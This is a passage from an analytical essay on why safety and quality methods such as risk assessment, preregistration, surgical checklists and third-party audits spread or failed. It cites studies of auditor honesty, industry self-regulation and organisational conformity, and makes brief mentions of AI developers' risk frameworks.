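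DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, describe three pressures that make organisations resemble each other. Coercive pressure comes from sources such as a law or a funder's demand. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others, especially when they are uncertain. Normative pressure comes from shared professional training and from people changing jobs. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, gives the example of a New York public television station that was struggling after deep cuts to its government funding. Its consultants advised it to replace its small independent departments with a more top-down structure, partly to look modern.

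Copying helps explain how risk frameworks spread among AI developers before any law required them, when nobody knew whether they worked. It does not explain why some companies later diverged, as when Meta and Mistral lost about 30 points or more on a transparency index. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, notes that DiMaggio and Powell never meant to claim that convergence matters more than divergence. The two companies' divergence therefore does not refute their theory, but the theory does little to predict when a company will stop copying.

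### Who pays the inspector

Paperwork is easy to produce, so getting people to use a method faithfully presumably takes a gain for the user, a respected local leader or an inspector. The chemical industry tried to rely on peer pressure instead. Jennifer Nash writes that public distrust drove its American trade association to impose a code of environmental practice, called Responsible Care, on its own members. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme and concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

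The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox compared about 1,500 chemical companies, allowing for plant size and products. Members of the programme improved their pollution control significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. Companies with the most to hide may have been the keenest to join, so this does not prove that membership made companies worse.

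Requiring an inspection is not enough if the inspected company chooses and pays the inspector. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The written rules were strict, and an auditor caught cheating could lose their certificate. But factories often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the readings. When independent technicians repeated the measurements at ordinary factories, they found that auditors had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits.

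For half of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had technicians repeat a fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. The factories then polluted less, especially the dirtiest ones. Auditors who worked for both groups reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most.

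Government inspectors can also change behavior. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) found that injury rates fell 9.4% at randomly inspected workplaces compared with others, with a plausible range of 2% to 18%.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described much auditing as a ritual in which auditors check an organisation's records of its own controls and everyone feels reassured. This description fits the ordinary audits in Gujarat and a hospital that counts ticked forms. But the same auditors in Gujarat stopped performing a ritual when their pay and the risk of being caught changed. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), Power accepts that auditing does not inherently undermine what it measures and may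 add value.

Inspection can still miss its target, as it did on Piper Alpha only weeks before the explosion.

The evidence that local opinion leaders improve practice is fairly good. Cochrane's *Are local opinion leaders effective in promoting best practice of healthcare professionals* covers 24 trials in which respected colleagues promoted better practice. Compliance typically rose by 10.8 percentage points, a larger rise than in the reviews of leaflets and feedback, though the three reviews cover different studies. Few of the trials measured whether patients did better.

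A benefit encourages practitioners to follow a method only if they must follow it to get the benefit. Nuclear plant owners saved money by using their risk models in calculations for the regulator, so they had to keep the models in working order. Economists who registered a trial after it had ended, however, could gain a publication without limiting their choices.

The claim is hard to disprove because almost any success will involve a leader, an observer or a reward. The closest case to a counterexample is the orthopaedic unit where compliance with the surgical checklist rose steeply after a teaching programme, but someone there was also auditing its use. A stricter test would compare similar hospitals that each added only one of the three, and none of the eight cases includes such a comparison.

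### Which objections held up

Practitioners were often right about what a method could not do. Hanauer's complaint that analysts can't think of every accident remains true of every PRA. Defence lawyers are right that they can't question a score whose workings are secret, and critics are right that a score built on arrest records can carry over biased policing. Psychologists who feared that preregistration would take a long time were largely right. Surgeons who found that the sign-out did not fit the end of an operation had identified a fault in its design.

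None of this shows that refusing the method was right. PRA's list of possible accidents is incomplete, but NASA's managers, who didn't use PRA, underestimated the shuttle's risk of failure by a factor of at least several hundred.

Other objections proved wrong. The example of the two revolvers refutes the argument that averages don't apply to a unique patient. Few psychologists who preregistered a study had their idea stolen, and the surgical checklist did not make operations in Calgary significantly longer. SB 53 mostly spared the small companies that OpenAI said it would burden.

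Some disputes remain open:

- whether experts make enough good exceptions to a formula to justify letting them override it
- whether preregistration makes researchers less adventurous
- whether ACH helps with problems messier than the ones in the experiments
- whether writing a safety case makes engineers look for reassurance, as Nancy Leveson argues
- whether today's dangerous-capability tests predict real harm

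When practitioners first raised these objections, the fears that later came true sounded no more plausible than the others. A medical researcher in 2004, for example, had good reason to fear that rivals would read the registry. Only people who tried the methods and kept records could find out which fears came true.

### Methods that nobody took up

These eight methods are well known because people adopted them, which limits what the comparison can show. In four of the eight cases, a disaster in the field came before the mandate. If 40 other methods also had a disaster in their field and then disappeared, disasters would have led to a mandate for 4 methods out of 44, or 9%. If there were no such forgotten methods, the figure would be 100%. The table is equally compatible with both figures.

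A few of the methods in these cases failed to spread. General Electric's statisticians gave up on calculating the risk of a reactor disaster in the 1950s. After a year, NeurIPS dropped its compulsory statements about a paper's effects on society. The intelligence agencies never made forecasting tournaments a central part of their work. The first two fit the pattern, since General Electric's engineers got little they could use from the calculation and reviewers could not check the statements. The tournaments are harder to explain, because they had good evidence and a sponsor inside the government.

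Several influences on adoption also occurred together. The medical editors announced their rule three months after the lawsuit against GlaxoSmithKline, and nobody can say how researchers would have responded to the rule without the scandal, or to the scandal without the rule. Hospitals that received training in the surgical checklist usually had enthusiastic leaders too. Even many of the randomised trials of feedback combined it with teaching or reminders. The order of events can rule out some explanations, as when a law came before the evidence for a method, but it can't show how much each influence contributed when they began within months of each other.

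The figures for the gap between reported and observed use are not comparable either. The figure for psychologists compares a survey of people with a count of articles, while the figure for intelligence analysts compares one agency's survey with other agencies' finished papers. Methods differ even within surgery. Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, used data that hospitals collected about themselves, while Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues (2018), in *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist*, sent independent observers into the operating theatres of an Austrian hospital. One field can therefore look worse than another because somebody checked it more carefully. Nobody has measured the gap in three of the eight cases, including nuclear power and chemical plants, the two in which a single failure can do the most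 damage.
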